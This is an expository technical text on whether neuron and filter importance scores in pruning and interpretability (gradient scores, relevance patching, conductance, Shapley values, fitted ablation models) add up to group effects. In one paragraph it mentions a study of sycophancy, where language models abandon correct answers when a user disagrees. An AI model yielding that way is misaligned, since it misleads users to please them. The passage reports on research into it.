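Deleting m alone would involve only the diagonal entry Hₘₘ. The other entries assign m half of its cross term with every other parameter, as if every parameter were being deleted. In practice, Molchanov and colleagues keep only the diagonal entry. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they had too little memory for any second derivatives.

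A filter has many parameters, so they also need a way to combine the parameters' terms into one score. They consider two:

- square the sum, (Σ gₛwₛ)²
- sum the squares, Σ (gₛwₛ)²

Removing a filter sets all its parameters to zero at once, and the first-order change in loss is the sum of the parameters' terms, apart from the sign. Squaring this sum therefore gives the squared first-order change, which equals the sum of the individual squares plus twice the product of every pair of terms. Summing the squares instead drops those products. For a filter with two parameters whose terms are 0.3 and −0.3, squaring the sum gives 0 and summing the squares gives 0.18. If both terms are 0.3, the results are 0.36 and 0.18. The products come from first derivatives, so squaring the sum still leaves out the second-order cross terms.

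A gate, meaning a coefficient fixed at 1 that multiplies the filter's output, gives the square of the sum without adding up the parameters' terms. The slope of the loss with respect to the gate equals that sum, so the squared slope is the score. Mozer and Smolensky's hypothetical coefficient worked in much the same way.

Squaring the sum was unreliable for filters with many parameters, because the average gradient approaches zero as training converges. Molchanov and colleagues therefore sum the squares when they score a filter's weights directly. They use gates mainly after batch normalisation, so that each gate combines only two parameters, the learned scale and shift that this step applies after rescaling the filter's output to a standard spread.

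The accuracy of the scores depends heavily on where the gate is placed. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, moving the gate from after the normalisation to before it cut the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first convolution in each block. This is probably because the normalisation undoes any small shrinking of a filter's output, so the slope is close to zero even if removing the filter entirely would do damage.

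Molchanov and colleagues treat different filters as independent, whichever score they use within a filter. For a group of filters, the squared first-order change would be the average of (Σ hₘ)², where hₘ is the slope at filter m's gate. Expanding the square gives a product for every pair of filters, but the method uses only the averages of the individual hₘ². They interpret these averages as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the slopes vary and how much they vary together, and the missing products are in its off-diagonal entries. If the slopes have equal variance and correlation ρ, the squared first-order change for k filters is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the sum of their scores, by the same calculation as for correlated contributions.

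### Agreement with measured importance

Molchanov and colleagues checked their scores against what they called the oracle, the change in loss on a few thousand images when one filter at a time is set to zero. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the oracle across all layers of three image classifiers. The correlation is 1 if both rank the filters the same way and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

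| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after normalisation (square of the sum) | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Filter weights (sum of squares) | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Earlier output-based Taylor score | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Size of the weights | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

The third row is the earlier method of Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, which applies the Taylor series to a filter's output instead of its parameters. It treats all layers as equally important and rescales the scores within each layer to make them comparable. This works on VGG11, where each layer feeds only the next, but fails on the other two networks, which have connections that skip layers.

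Pruning ResNet-101 with the gate score removed 30% of its parameters and 40% of its arithmetic operations, and raised its error rate on ImageNet only from 22.63% to 22.65%. That result also depended on the number of filters removed at a time and on further training between removals.

### Separate scores in large language models

Computing gradient scores for large language models takes a lot of memory. *TriSP* (2026) notes that it requires storing a gradient for every weight. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, use neuron scores to decide which neurons to train further, and found that computing gradient scores takes as much memory as training the whole model. To use less memory, they nudge all the weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and estimate the gradient from the difference in loss.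 Even with 2,048 such estimates, they expected to misidentify more than 20% of the top tenth of neurons.

Many methods therefore use activations and weights alone. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, score each neuron by the average squared size of what it adds to its layer's output:

sⱼ = (average of aⱼ²) · ‖wⱼ‖²,

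where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of its vector of output weights. Their method, LayerTrim, picks the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least and deletes the lowest-scoring neurons from the MLPs in those layers. In Qwen3-14B, it deletes 10,752 of the 17,408 neurons in each chosen MLP.

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so for a single layer we can calculate exactly what adding up the scores leaves out. The average squared change in the output from deleting a set of neurons is the sum of their scores plus, for each pair, twice the average of aᵢaⱼ times the dot product of the two neurons' output weights. The neurons that LayerTrim deletes from one MLP form about 58 million pairs. If all these neurons' contributions were the same size, an average correlation of only 0.0001 between them would make the true change about twice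 the sum of the scores.

Lim and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the measured change in the layer's output and found a Spearman correlation of 0.999. Each point in that comparison is a layer with a certain number of neurons deleted. Both quantities grow as more neurons are deleted, and both differ between layers, so the correlation could be close to 1 even if the sum were off by a factor of two everywhere. The correlation also doesn't show whether the ranking picks the best group of a given size within a layer. They tested the ranking more directly by replacing it with a greedy search that includes the pair terms. The two methods produced pruned models with similar average accuracy, and the ranking was 13.2 times faster.

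The score also does not account for anything after the MLP. A change in the layer's output may matter a lot or very little, depending on its direction and on how later layers process it. LayerTrim measures all its scores on the intact model but trims 14 or 18 MLPs at once, so the scores also leave out interactions between layers.

Even so, LayerTrim works better than several alternatives. After it made deletions equal in size to 7 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, the model averaged 68.3% on five reasoning and coding benchmarks, down from 76.7%. The method in *CoCurve* (2026), which does model interactions, averaged only 27.1% in the same comparison. However, LayerTrim prunes only MLPs, and Lim and colleagues found that pruning attention was particularly harmful, so the gap may come more from which parts each method prunes than from how it scores them.

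Other recent scores leave out even more. *SPQ* (2026) scores each MLP neuron by its average absolute or squared activation, ignoring the size of its output weights. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) combines activation statistics with the size of a neuron's input weights and removes the lowest-scoring 30% of neurons in every layer. In Lim and colleagues' tests, leaving the output weights out of the score lowered the average on two benchmarks from 57.1% to 54.6%. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about five percentage points on one benchmark.

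### Are the removals small?

A Taylor series is accurate close to the intact network, so a common argument is that the neglected terms hardly matter if each removal is small. This supports Le Cun and colleagues' quadratic assumption but not their diagonal one. At a minimum of the loss, the first-order terms are zero, and the diagonal and cross terms shrink at the same rate as the weights get smaller. The sum of single scores therefore omits the same share of the damage however small the weights are, as with the cancelling neurons earlier.

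A related argument is that the deletions are too few to matter. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, examined this argument in a case that seems ideal for it. They studied why language models give up correct answers when a user disagrees. They scored each weight once, using a first-order estimate of how much deleting it would raise the loss on replies that gave in to the user. They then set the 1,000 chosen weights to zero together, in models with billions of weights.

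Shapira and colleagues note that this procedure ignores the diagonal terms, the cross terms and everything beyond second order. They point out that two weights with low scores may have a large joint effect, and two with high scores may be partly redundant. Deleting few weights doesn't guarantee that the ignored terms are small, because the curvature may be concentrated in the weights that the method selects. Deleting few weights does help somewhat in this case, because training didn't minimise the loss on these particular replies, so the first-order part need not be zero.

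The selection also departs from additivity because Shapira and colleagues convert each score to a percentile within its weight matrix before comparing weights across matrices. The 1,000 weights they choose may therefore not be the ones with the largest total score, which would be the best choice if effects added. These departures do not undermine the effects they report, because they measured the model's behaviour after deleting the weights, but another set of 1,000 weights might have had a larger effect.

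It is harder to claim that a change is small when it removes a whole neuron or filter. Removing any filter moves its gate all the way from 1 to 0, so a low gradient score means only that the loss is flat near 1. That score can be misleading, as it is for gates placed before batch normalisation. Adding the diagonal second derivative raised their correlation for the first convolution in each block only from 0.275 to 0.376.

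### A few units at a time

Adding single scores is easier to justify when units are removed in small batches and the rest are re-scored after each batch, because each new set of scores reflects the removals so far. Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 of ResNet-101's 20,096 filters in batches of 100. Those 10,000 filters form about 50 million pairs, of which 495,000, or 1%, fall within the same batch. In the other 99%, removing the first filter can change the second filter's score before the second is removed. Removing all 10,000 filters at once led to a higher final error.

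However, re-scoring can't restore a pruned filter that turns out to matter once others are removed. Molchanov and colleagues also average each score over successive rounds with a coefficient of 0.9, so a new measurement counts for only a tenth of the updated score. This reduces noise, but it also makes the score slow to reflect a sudden rise in a filter's importance when its duplicate is removed.

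They suggest choosing the batch size according to how correlated the neurons are, and usually remove about 2% of the original filters per round. LayerTrim, by contrast, deletes more than half of an MLP's neurons after scoring them once, so it has to rely on the sum of the scores.

### What a high correlation can't show

The correlations in the table compare estimated and measured single-neuron effects. They test whether each term of the additive estimate is right, but not whether the terms add up to the group effect. In the earlier example with duplicate neurons A and B, a score of 0 for each matches its measured effect, yet removing both has an effect of 10.

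In Molchanov and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-18, removing filters in the order of their measured effects on the intact network did clearly worse than remeasuring the effects as pruning went on. Ranking filters by their exact single effects can therefore still lead to poor choices about which to remove.

The Optimal Brain Damage score had a correlation of 0.901 with the oracle across the same network, but pruning with it worked badly without further training. Molchanov and colleagues explain that they squared the scores to compute the correlation but used the signed scores for pruning, as the original method prescribes. In a deep network, some diagonal second derivatives are negative, so the method removes the corresponding filters first because their scores predict that the loss will fall. In their experiments, removing these filters made the network unstable instead.

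Interactions can also be strongest among the units with the lowest separate scores, which would be deleted first. *CoCurve* found that 87 of 768 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a low separate score but strong coupling to other units.

### Repair by further training

After pruning, the remaining network is often fine-tuned, meaning trained further. If fine-tuning restores the accuracy, a poor estimate of the initial damage may not matter in practice. But the final accuracy then depends on both which units were removed and how well the network recovers, so a high final accuracy doesn't prove that the scores were right.

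Molchanov and colleagues also pruned ResNet-20, an image classifier smaller than ResNet-18, keeping about 35% of the filters in the layers they pruned. After fine-tuning, accuracy was between 89.7% and 89.8% for the first-order score, the second-order score, Optimal Brain Damage and the measured effects, even though these scores differ in the derivatives they use and Optimal Brain Damage had pruned ResNet-18 badly without fine-tuning.

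Fine-tuning didn't make up for every choice of filters to remove. In the same test, random pruning reached only 71.5%, and removing the filters with the smallest weights reached 62.0%. In other experiments, though, randomly pruned networks have recovered about as well as carefully pruned ones, so the choice doesn't always matter much after fine-tuning.

Some methods repair the network with a calculation instead of more training. *CORP* (2026) ranks MLP channels by their average squared activation, deletes the lowest, and then adjusts the remaining weights so that the surviving channels reproduce as much as possible of what the deleted ones contributed. The adjustment uses the correlations between deleted and surviving channels, but the ranking does not. The ranking would therefore keep a high-scoring channel even if the other channels could largely replace it and deleting it would do little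 harm.

Fine-tuning afterwards can justify adding single scores only in pruning. Someone who prunes a network cares about how well it works afterwards, so damage that fine-tuning can undo is acceptable. The purpose of attribution is to find which neurons produce a behaviour in the network as it stands, and retraining would change that network.

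## Attribution scores that add up, and what their sum means

Attribution can't rely on retraining, so the scores themselves matter more. Several attribution scores satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up exactly to the difference between the output for the input and the output for a reference point, such as a blank image. Completeness is much weaker than the independence assumption, because it doesn't guarantee that the scores of a smaller group add up to the effect of ablating that group.

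### Scores from one slope

The simplest attribution score, activation times gradient, is the earlier gradient estimate of the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Attribution patching estimates the effect of giving the neuron its value from a second input instead. With aᵢ for the activation on the original input, aᵢ′ for the activation on the second input and m for the measure, the score is

sᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂m/∂aᵢ.

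Setting aᵢ′ to zero gives activation times gradient again.

Suppose we want to know which neurons lead a model to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". We run the model on this prompt and on a second one, "The parent", and record the activations. One backward pass from the logit margin on the first prompt gives the slopes. A neuron with an activation of 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and a slope of 0.5, gets a score of 1, so patching it should lower the margin by about 1. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts gets 0, however steep its slope, so the score leaves out neurons that matter equally for both.

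For each pair of prompts, the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. Activation patching, which measures the same effects directly, takes a separate run for every neuron.

Both gradient scores can be badly wrong when part of a network is saturated, so that its output no longer responds to its input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a network that doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. For an input of 1, the hidden neuron has a value of 2. This is beyond the cap, so the slope and the score are both 0, although setting the neuron to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. The score can also be too large. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, the slope is 1 and the score is 1.1, but the entire output is only 0.1.

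In large networks these errors can make the scores almost useless. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts that end just before the name of someone receiving an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006 (a perfect positive linear relationship would give 1). Each unit was the whole output of an MLP, so the result doesn't show how accurate the method is for single neurons.

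An earlier paper, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), focused on misses, which are components that matter but get a low score. It identified two kinds of failure that cause misses, changed attribution patching in two ways to address them, and added a method for bounding the probability that some misses remain. Misses are the more harmful error when researchers use the fast scores to choose candidates for real ablations, because components left off the list never get tested. Even without the changes, attribution patching did better than every other fast approximation the paper tested.

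### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching, which keeps the difference in activations but computes the slope differently. The forward pass is unchanged. During the backward pass, the method holds constant, at their current values, the number that normalisation divides by, the weights with which attention mixes tokens, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. This leaves a copy of the network in which only the gates are nonlinear. In the same test on GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, although the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

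The gates need a separate rule because they multiply two values. For a product a · b, each factor times its gradient is ab, so the two scores add up to twice the output. The "half rule" divides the gradient by two at each such product. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores are then complete and that their total stays the same from layer to layer.

Scores that satisfy completeness can match the single-neuron effects only if those effects already add up to the joint effect. In the jointly needed pair from earlier, a · b, each single effect is 1, and the joint effect is also 1. The half rule changes each score from 1 to ½, so the scores add up to the joint effect, but each is only half the neuron's single effect.

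Relevance patching doesn't fix saturation either. The redundant pair from earlier, min(1, a + b) with both activations at 1, can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The ReLU is off at that point, so its factor is 0, and holding that factor constant gives both neurons a score of 0. The scores are complete for the simplified copy, whose output stays at 1 for any a and b, but not for the real network, whose output falls to 0 if both neurons are ablated.

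Arora and colleagues applied relevance patching to single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, on four sets of sentences that test subject-verb agreement. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the other MLP neurons to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the logit margin, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. They call this second result completeness too, but it is a property of the selected group, not of the scores. With path-integrated scores, described below, matching these results took more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

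This is better evidence than a correlation with single-neuron effects, because it measures what the chosen neurons do as a group. It still doesn't show that the sum of their scores predicts the group's effect, or that no smaller group would be enough. The advantage over simpler gradient methods also depends on what is being scored. On a benchmark that scores connections between attention heads and MLPs, relevance patching and a plain gradient method had the same average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random scores.

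*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses relevance patching on MLP neurons more cautiously, treating the scores as hypotheses about which neurons have a causal effect. That caution seems right, since even the choice of where to compute the slope can change the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the slope on the altered input instead of the original one. The redundant pair has a true joint effect of 1, but its scores add up to 0 when the slopes are computed at the intact values, where both slopes are 0, and to 2 when they are computed at the ablated values, where both are 1.

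### Averaging the slope along a path

One way to avoid choosing an endpoint is to average the slope over everything in between. Integrated gradients, a method for scoring the features of an input, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x and adds up the slopes on the way. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons and called the resulting score conductance. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and F is the output, the conductance of a neuron with activation y is

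∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

In practice, one divides the path into steps, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, and adds up the products. Suppose the activations of both neurons in the redundant pair rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until a + b reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that, so each neuron has a conductance of ½.

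Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each small step, the change in the output is the sum, over all neurons in the layer, of the slope times the change in activation. Adding up the steps gives the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). If part of the signal bypasses the layer, as the residual stream bypasses each MLP in a transformer, the sum has to include that part too.

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. The original implementation was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then showed that conductance is the same as integrated gradients along the path the hidden layer follows, which made it possible to compute conductance with standard tools.

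Other path-integrated scores differ in what moves along the path. In one variant, as Arora and colleagues write its formula, only the neuron being scored moves, while everything that doesn't depend on it keeps its value from the original input. Integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change, so this score is exactly the neuron's single effect, which is 0 for each neuron in the redundant pair. Scoring many neurons with the same ten backward passes requires moving them together, so a fast implementation can't follow that formula exactly. Two scores both called integrated gradients may therefore measure different things.

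For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated the ten highest-scoring filters in an Inception image classifier, one at a time. Conductance correlated with the measured effects at 0.79, and activation times gradient at 0.92. They point out that ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, so the test favours the gradient score. Conductance's lower correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because a complete score has to give redundant filters some credit even if ablating any one of them has no effect.

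They also ablated filters together, and removing an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters, chosen by conductance, was enough to change the predicted label. When they instead chose filters by internal influence, which adds up the slopes along the path without multiplying them by the change in activation, ablating the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. Without the same test for activation times gradient, which takes less computation, we can't tell whether choosing filters by conductance gave better groups.

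### What completeness guarantees

Completeness is a single equation about one group, all the neurons in a layer. For the redundant pair, any two scores that sum to 1 are complete, including ½ and ½, 1 and 0, and 5 and −4.

Even a sensible complete score can give the wrong effect for every smaller group. In the earlier example with three interchangeable neurons, min(1, a + b + c), each neuron has a conductance of ⅓. Any two have a total conductance of ⅔, yet ablating both changes nothing. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of a set of neurons as the sum of its members' conductances. That sum reasonably measures how much of the output passed through the set, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of removing the set, since other neurons may compensate.

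Completeness holds for each layer separately, so adding scores from different layers counts the same contribution again at every layer it passes through. In the earlier example where neuron i feeds neuron j, both have a conductance of 1, so their scores add up to twice the joint effect.

A case study by Arora and colleagues shows that such a total can exceed the output. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and kept every neuron whose relevance score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This left 257 neurons, so their scores add up to at least 1.28 times that logit sum. This is possible because many of the neurons are in different layers, and because other neurons can have negative scores.

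They then sorted 23 of these neurons into six clusters by what each seemed to respond to, and multiplied the activations in each cluster by a common factor. Scaling five of the clusters changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Scaling the other cluster, which contained six neurons related to the idea of a state, didn't change the top answer, although each of those neurons had passed the threshold. It may still have changed the probabilities, but the neurons' individual scores were a poor guide to whether the cluster could change the answer.

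### Shapley values

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it, called the Shapley value. To apply it to neurons, imagine ablating all n neurons one after another in a random order. The Shapley value of neuron i is the extra damage from ablating i when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [Δ(C and i) − Δ(C)] / N(C), summing over all groups C that don't contain i.

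N(C) is the number of groups without i that have the same size as C. Dividing by N(C) gives each size the same total weight, because i is equally likely to come first, second or last.

With two neurons there are only two orders. If a comes first, its extra damage is Δ(a). If it comes second, the extra damage is Δ(a,b) − Δ(b). The average of the two is

φₐ = Δ(a) + ½ · [Δ(a,b) − Δ(a) − Δ(b)],

which is the single effect plus half the interaction. In the very first example of an interaction, the single effects were 0.2 and 0.3 and the joint effect was 0.9. The interaction of 0.4 splits equally, so the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.5, and they add up to 0.9.

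Larger interactions are shared out in the same way. In terms of the exact expansion given earlier, in which every subset T has its own interaction term I(T),

φᵢ = Σ I(T) / |T|, summing over all subsets T that contain i.

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the neurons involved, so each neuron gets half of a pair's interaction, a third of a triple's, and so on. Adding up the values of all neurons therefore counts every interaction exactly once, which makes Shapley values complete, meaning that they sum to the neurons' joint effect.

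Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, list the properties that together uniquely determine this way of dividing the total. A neuron that never affects the measure gets zero. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every group get the same value. If the measure is the sum of two others, such as the accuracies on two sets of images, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two. This last property, called additivity, concerns adding measures and doesn't imply that the effects of neurons add.

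Shapley values account for interactions, but summing them over a group S doesn't give the group's effect, Δ(S). The sum includes each interaction within S in full, as it should, but also a share of every interaction between members of S and neurons outside it. Those interactions don't affect Δ(S), because the outside neurons are still intact. In the redundant pair, a's value of ½ comes entirely from the effect of removing both a and b.

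The two neurons of the jointly needed pair also have a Shapley value of ½ each. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two neurons that can replace each other from two that only work together, even though deleting one neuron removes none of the output in the first case and all of it in the second.

Shapley values can also rank groups wrongly. The three cancelling neurons from earlier contribute 2, −2 and 1 to an output with a target of 1. Their single effects on the squared error are 4, 4 and 1, and their Shapley values are 2, −2 and 1. If we deleted the two neurons with the lowest Shapley values, −2 and 1, the error would rise by 1. Deleting the neurons that contribute 2 and −2 would leave the error at 0. Choosing by Shapley values is still safer here than choosing by single effects, which could lead us to delete the neurons that contribute 2 and 1 and raise the error by 9.

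### Neuron Shapley in practice

An exact calculation requires the effects of all 2ⁿ groups, so in practice people sample random orders of the neurons. Each order takes n evaluations, as many as measuring every neuron's effect individually, and a reliable average needs many orders.

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation with two shortcuts. The first is to stop going through each removal order once the network's performance falls below a threshold, and to count the effects of all later removals as zero. The second uses a method for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of finding the best of many options by sampling them. The method keeps a confidence interval for each neuron's value and stops sampling a neuron once its interval no longer contains the k-th highest value, because it is then clear whether the neuron is in the top k.

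They tested the second shortcut on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 2,976 filters, using k = 100. Ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters and gave nearly the same ranking. Stopping early cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Even with both savings, 10,000 samples per filter take about a thousand times as much computation as measuring each filter's effect once.

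Their main experiment was on Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. They ablated filters by replacing each output with its average over a set of images, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. They also reduced bias in a face classifier, without retraining it, by removing the filters responsible for biased predictions.

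These are measured joint effects, so they show that the method finds groups that matter a great deal. But random filters are a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show whether ranking filters by their single effects would have found a group just as damaging with a thousandth of the compute.

The early stopping also affects what the values measure on a large network. If accuracy collapses after the first few hundred removals, a filter can get credit only in the few orders that remove it before the collapse. In the rest, the network has already failed by the time the filter is removed. Most samples are therefore zero, which is one reason so many are needed, and the average mainly reflects the filter's effect when few other filters are missing.

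### Additive models fitted to random ablations

The scores so far come from a formula for each neuron. Another approach is to ablate many random groups, record the results, and find the scores whose sums best match them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) do this with linear regression in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each input, they fit an intercept and one coefficient per component, then predict the result of ablating a group by adding its members' coefficients to the intercept (up to a choice of sign). They acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong kind for a network with interactions, and ask how well it predicts anyway.

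The coefficients differ from single effects because each one is an average over many backgrounds. Suppose we ablate every neuron independently with probability p. The best-fitting coefficient for neuron i is then the average extra damage from ablating i while a random share p of the other neurons is also missing. Written with the same interaction terms as before, it is

βᵢ = Σ I(T) · p^(|T| − 1), summing over all subsets T that contain i.

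As p approaches zero, only the single effect remains. For a pair, the coefficient is the single effect plus p times the interaction. Averaging βᵢ over p from 0 to 1 turns each power of p into 1/|T| and gives the Shapley value. Single effects, fitted coefficients and Shapley values are therefore the same average taken over different backgrounds. The table compares them with the gradient scores on three pairs of neurons, all with activations of 1.

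| Score | Redundant: min(1, a + b) | Jointly needed: a · b | One neuron feeds the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effect | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Conductance | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Fitted coefficient, p = 5% | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| Effect of ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

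With p = 5%, only about one random ablation in 400 removes both neurons of a given pair, so that case hardly affects the fit. A fitted model can therefore predict the effects of random groups well and still be badly wrong about a redundant pair.

In a large group, though, weak interactions with many neurons can together change a coefficient a lot. Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the filters at a time in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 22,720 filters. Each filter's coefficient therefore includes its interactions with about 1,136 others, which don't influence the effect of ablating it alone.

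Fitting the models took 100,000 such ablations on ResNet-50, about 4.4 times as many as measuring every single effect would take. On new random groups of the same size, the correlation between predicted and actual logit margins was 0.65 on average. Adding up measured single effects gave only 0.34, the best result among the other methods. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each method explains, roughly 42% and 12%.

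Conductance correlated weakly with the measured results in all three image classifiers that Shah and colleagues tested, even though it is complete when computed exactly. This is evidence that completeness and additivity are distinct in real networks, though the researchers had to adapt conductance to their setting, in which an ablation sets a component's weights to zero.

The fitted sums failed to predict the remaining 58% of the variation in ResNet-50. Some of it must come from interactions that no additive model could represent, and some from errors in estimating 22,720 coefficients from 100,000 ablations, but the correlation doesn't show how much comes from each. For ResNet-18, a smaller classifier trained on a simpler set of images, the correlation was 0.74 for groups of 10% of the filters, the group size used in the fit, and 0.68 for groups of 15%.

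The size of a single coefficient is harder to interpret because, for each network, all the ablations used in the fit remove the same number of components. If we add a constant to every coefficient and adjust the intercept to compensate, the prediction for every group of that size stays the same. The data therefore determine how the components compare with one another, but not how much damage removing any one of them alone would do. Adding the constant doesn't change the ranking, but predictions for groups of other sizes depend on which of the equally good solutions the regression returns.

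The ranking is often enough. Shah and colleagues used it to choose filters whose ablation would change a classifier's behaviour on some images but not others. Ablating 8 of ResNet-50's filters lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs of faces, ablating 26 components raised accuracy on the subgroup it classified least accurately from 47% to 85%, while overall accuracy fell by 5%. They chose each group by adding single scores, which was good enough to find useful groups, though not necessarily the best ones.

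### Scores for paths and for sets of neurons

A recent approach scores whole routes through a network instead of single neurons. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, define a path as a sequence of neurons, one from each layer, that leads from the input to the output. Its contribution is the product of the slopes along the path, multiplied by the change in the input and integrated from the baseline to the actual input:

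∫ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) · … · (∂A_1/∂A_0) · (dA_0/dα) dα,

where A_l is the activation of the path's neuron in layer l. Adding up all the paths through a hidden neuron gives its conductance, and adding up all the paths from one input feature gives its integrated gradient. The contributions of all paths together equal the change in the output.

Path scores can explain why a neuron's score is low. Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. One first-layer neuron was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for 3. Of the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score, those that raised it nearly cancelled those that lowered it. The individual path contributions were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect. A neuron with only weak connections could have the same low neuron-level score,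 but here an ablation elsewhere in the network could disrupt the cancellation and give the neuron a substantial net effect.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. To find the k strongest without listing them all, Liu and colleagues build paths one neuron at a time, calculate an upper limit on what each partial path could contribute once complete, and always extend the one with the highest limit. A finished path whose contribution exceeds every remaining limit is the strongest one left. This worked on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ paths. The search returns the k paths with the largest individual contributions, but removing a different set of k paths together might do more damage.

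*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) also starts from paths and treats their scores much like probabilities. The scores of all paths add up to 1, although some can be negative. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the scores of all paths through it. The joint relevance of two neurons in different layers is the sum over the paths that pass through both, and dividing this by the relevance of one of them gives a conditional relevance. Because the total is 1 at every layer, scores from different layers are on the same scale.

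These definitions also correct the double counting between layers. Suppose neuron i has a relevance of 0.5, a later neuron j has 0.4, and the paths through both have 0.3. Ablating both neurons blocks every path through either one, and these paths have a total relevance of 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6, whereas adding the two neurons' relevances gives 0.9. When i only feeds j, as in the earlier example, the same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is the correct joint effect.

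Xiong and colleagues describe joint relevance as a measure of the interaction between two neurons. It measures how much of the output passes through both, which differs from the part of a joint effect that the single-neuron effects miss. The difference is clearest for two neurons in the same layer. In these frameworks a path has only one neuron per layer, so no path passes through both, and the pair's relevance is by definition the sum of their separate relevances. Each neuron of the redundant pair would have half of the relevance, and the path scores would not show that ablating only one of them has no effect.

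## How nearly effects add up in language models

The direct way to check an additive estimate is to ablate every subset of a small group of neurons and compare each result with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Two papers from November 2026 report this test on MLP neurons in language models, with results that look contradictory. Yavuz found that the effects nearly add up in groups of 12 neurons. Shilov and colleagues found that, in a group of six, removing any one neuron changes almost nothing, while removing all six has a very large effect. Much of this disagreement may come from how they ran the tests, especially what they measured.

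### Two tests of every subset

The six-neuron group is the one described at the start, which promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Both experiments change activations only at the last token of the prompt but otherwise have little in common.

| | Groups of 12 | Group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Choice of neurons | Largest single effects and gradient estimates on one question | Neurons that often have high gradient estimates on the same prompts |
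| Intervention | Zeroing, or patching in values from another question | Zeroing |
| Rest of the network | Intact | Nearly all other MLP neurons in the six layers zeroed |
| Measure | Logit margin between two answers | KL divergence of the next-token distribution |
| Subsets | 4,096 for each question | 64, averaged over 100 prompts |

The choice of neurons limits which interactions can appear. Each of Yavuz's groups contains the six neurons with the largest measured single effects and the six with the next-largest gradient estimates, so it would rarely include redundant neurons that have no effect when ablated alone. A group of neurons that often score highly on the same prompts is more likely to contain several that perform the same function.

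The effect of removing a neuron also depends on which other neurons are active. Shilov and colleagues zeroed about 86,000 other neurons before removing any member of the group, leaving only four that score highly on a large share of all prompts. Few neurons in those layers could then compensate for a missing one. The effects they report for removing one neuron therefore include its interactions with the neurons already zeroed, unlike the usual single-neuron effects, which are measured in an intact network.

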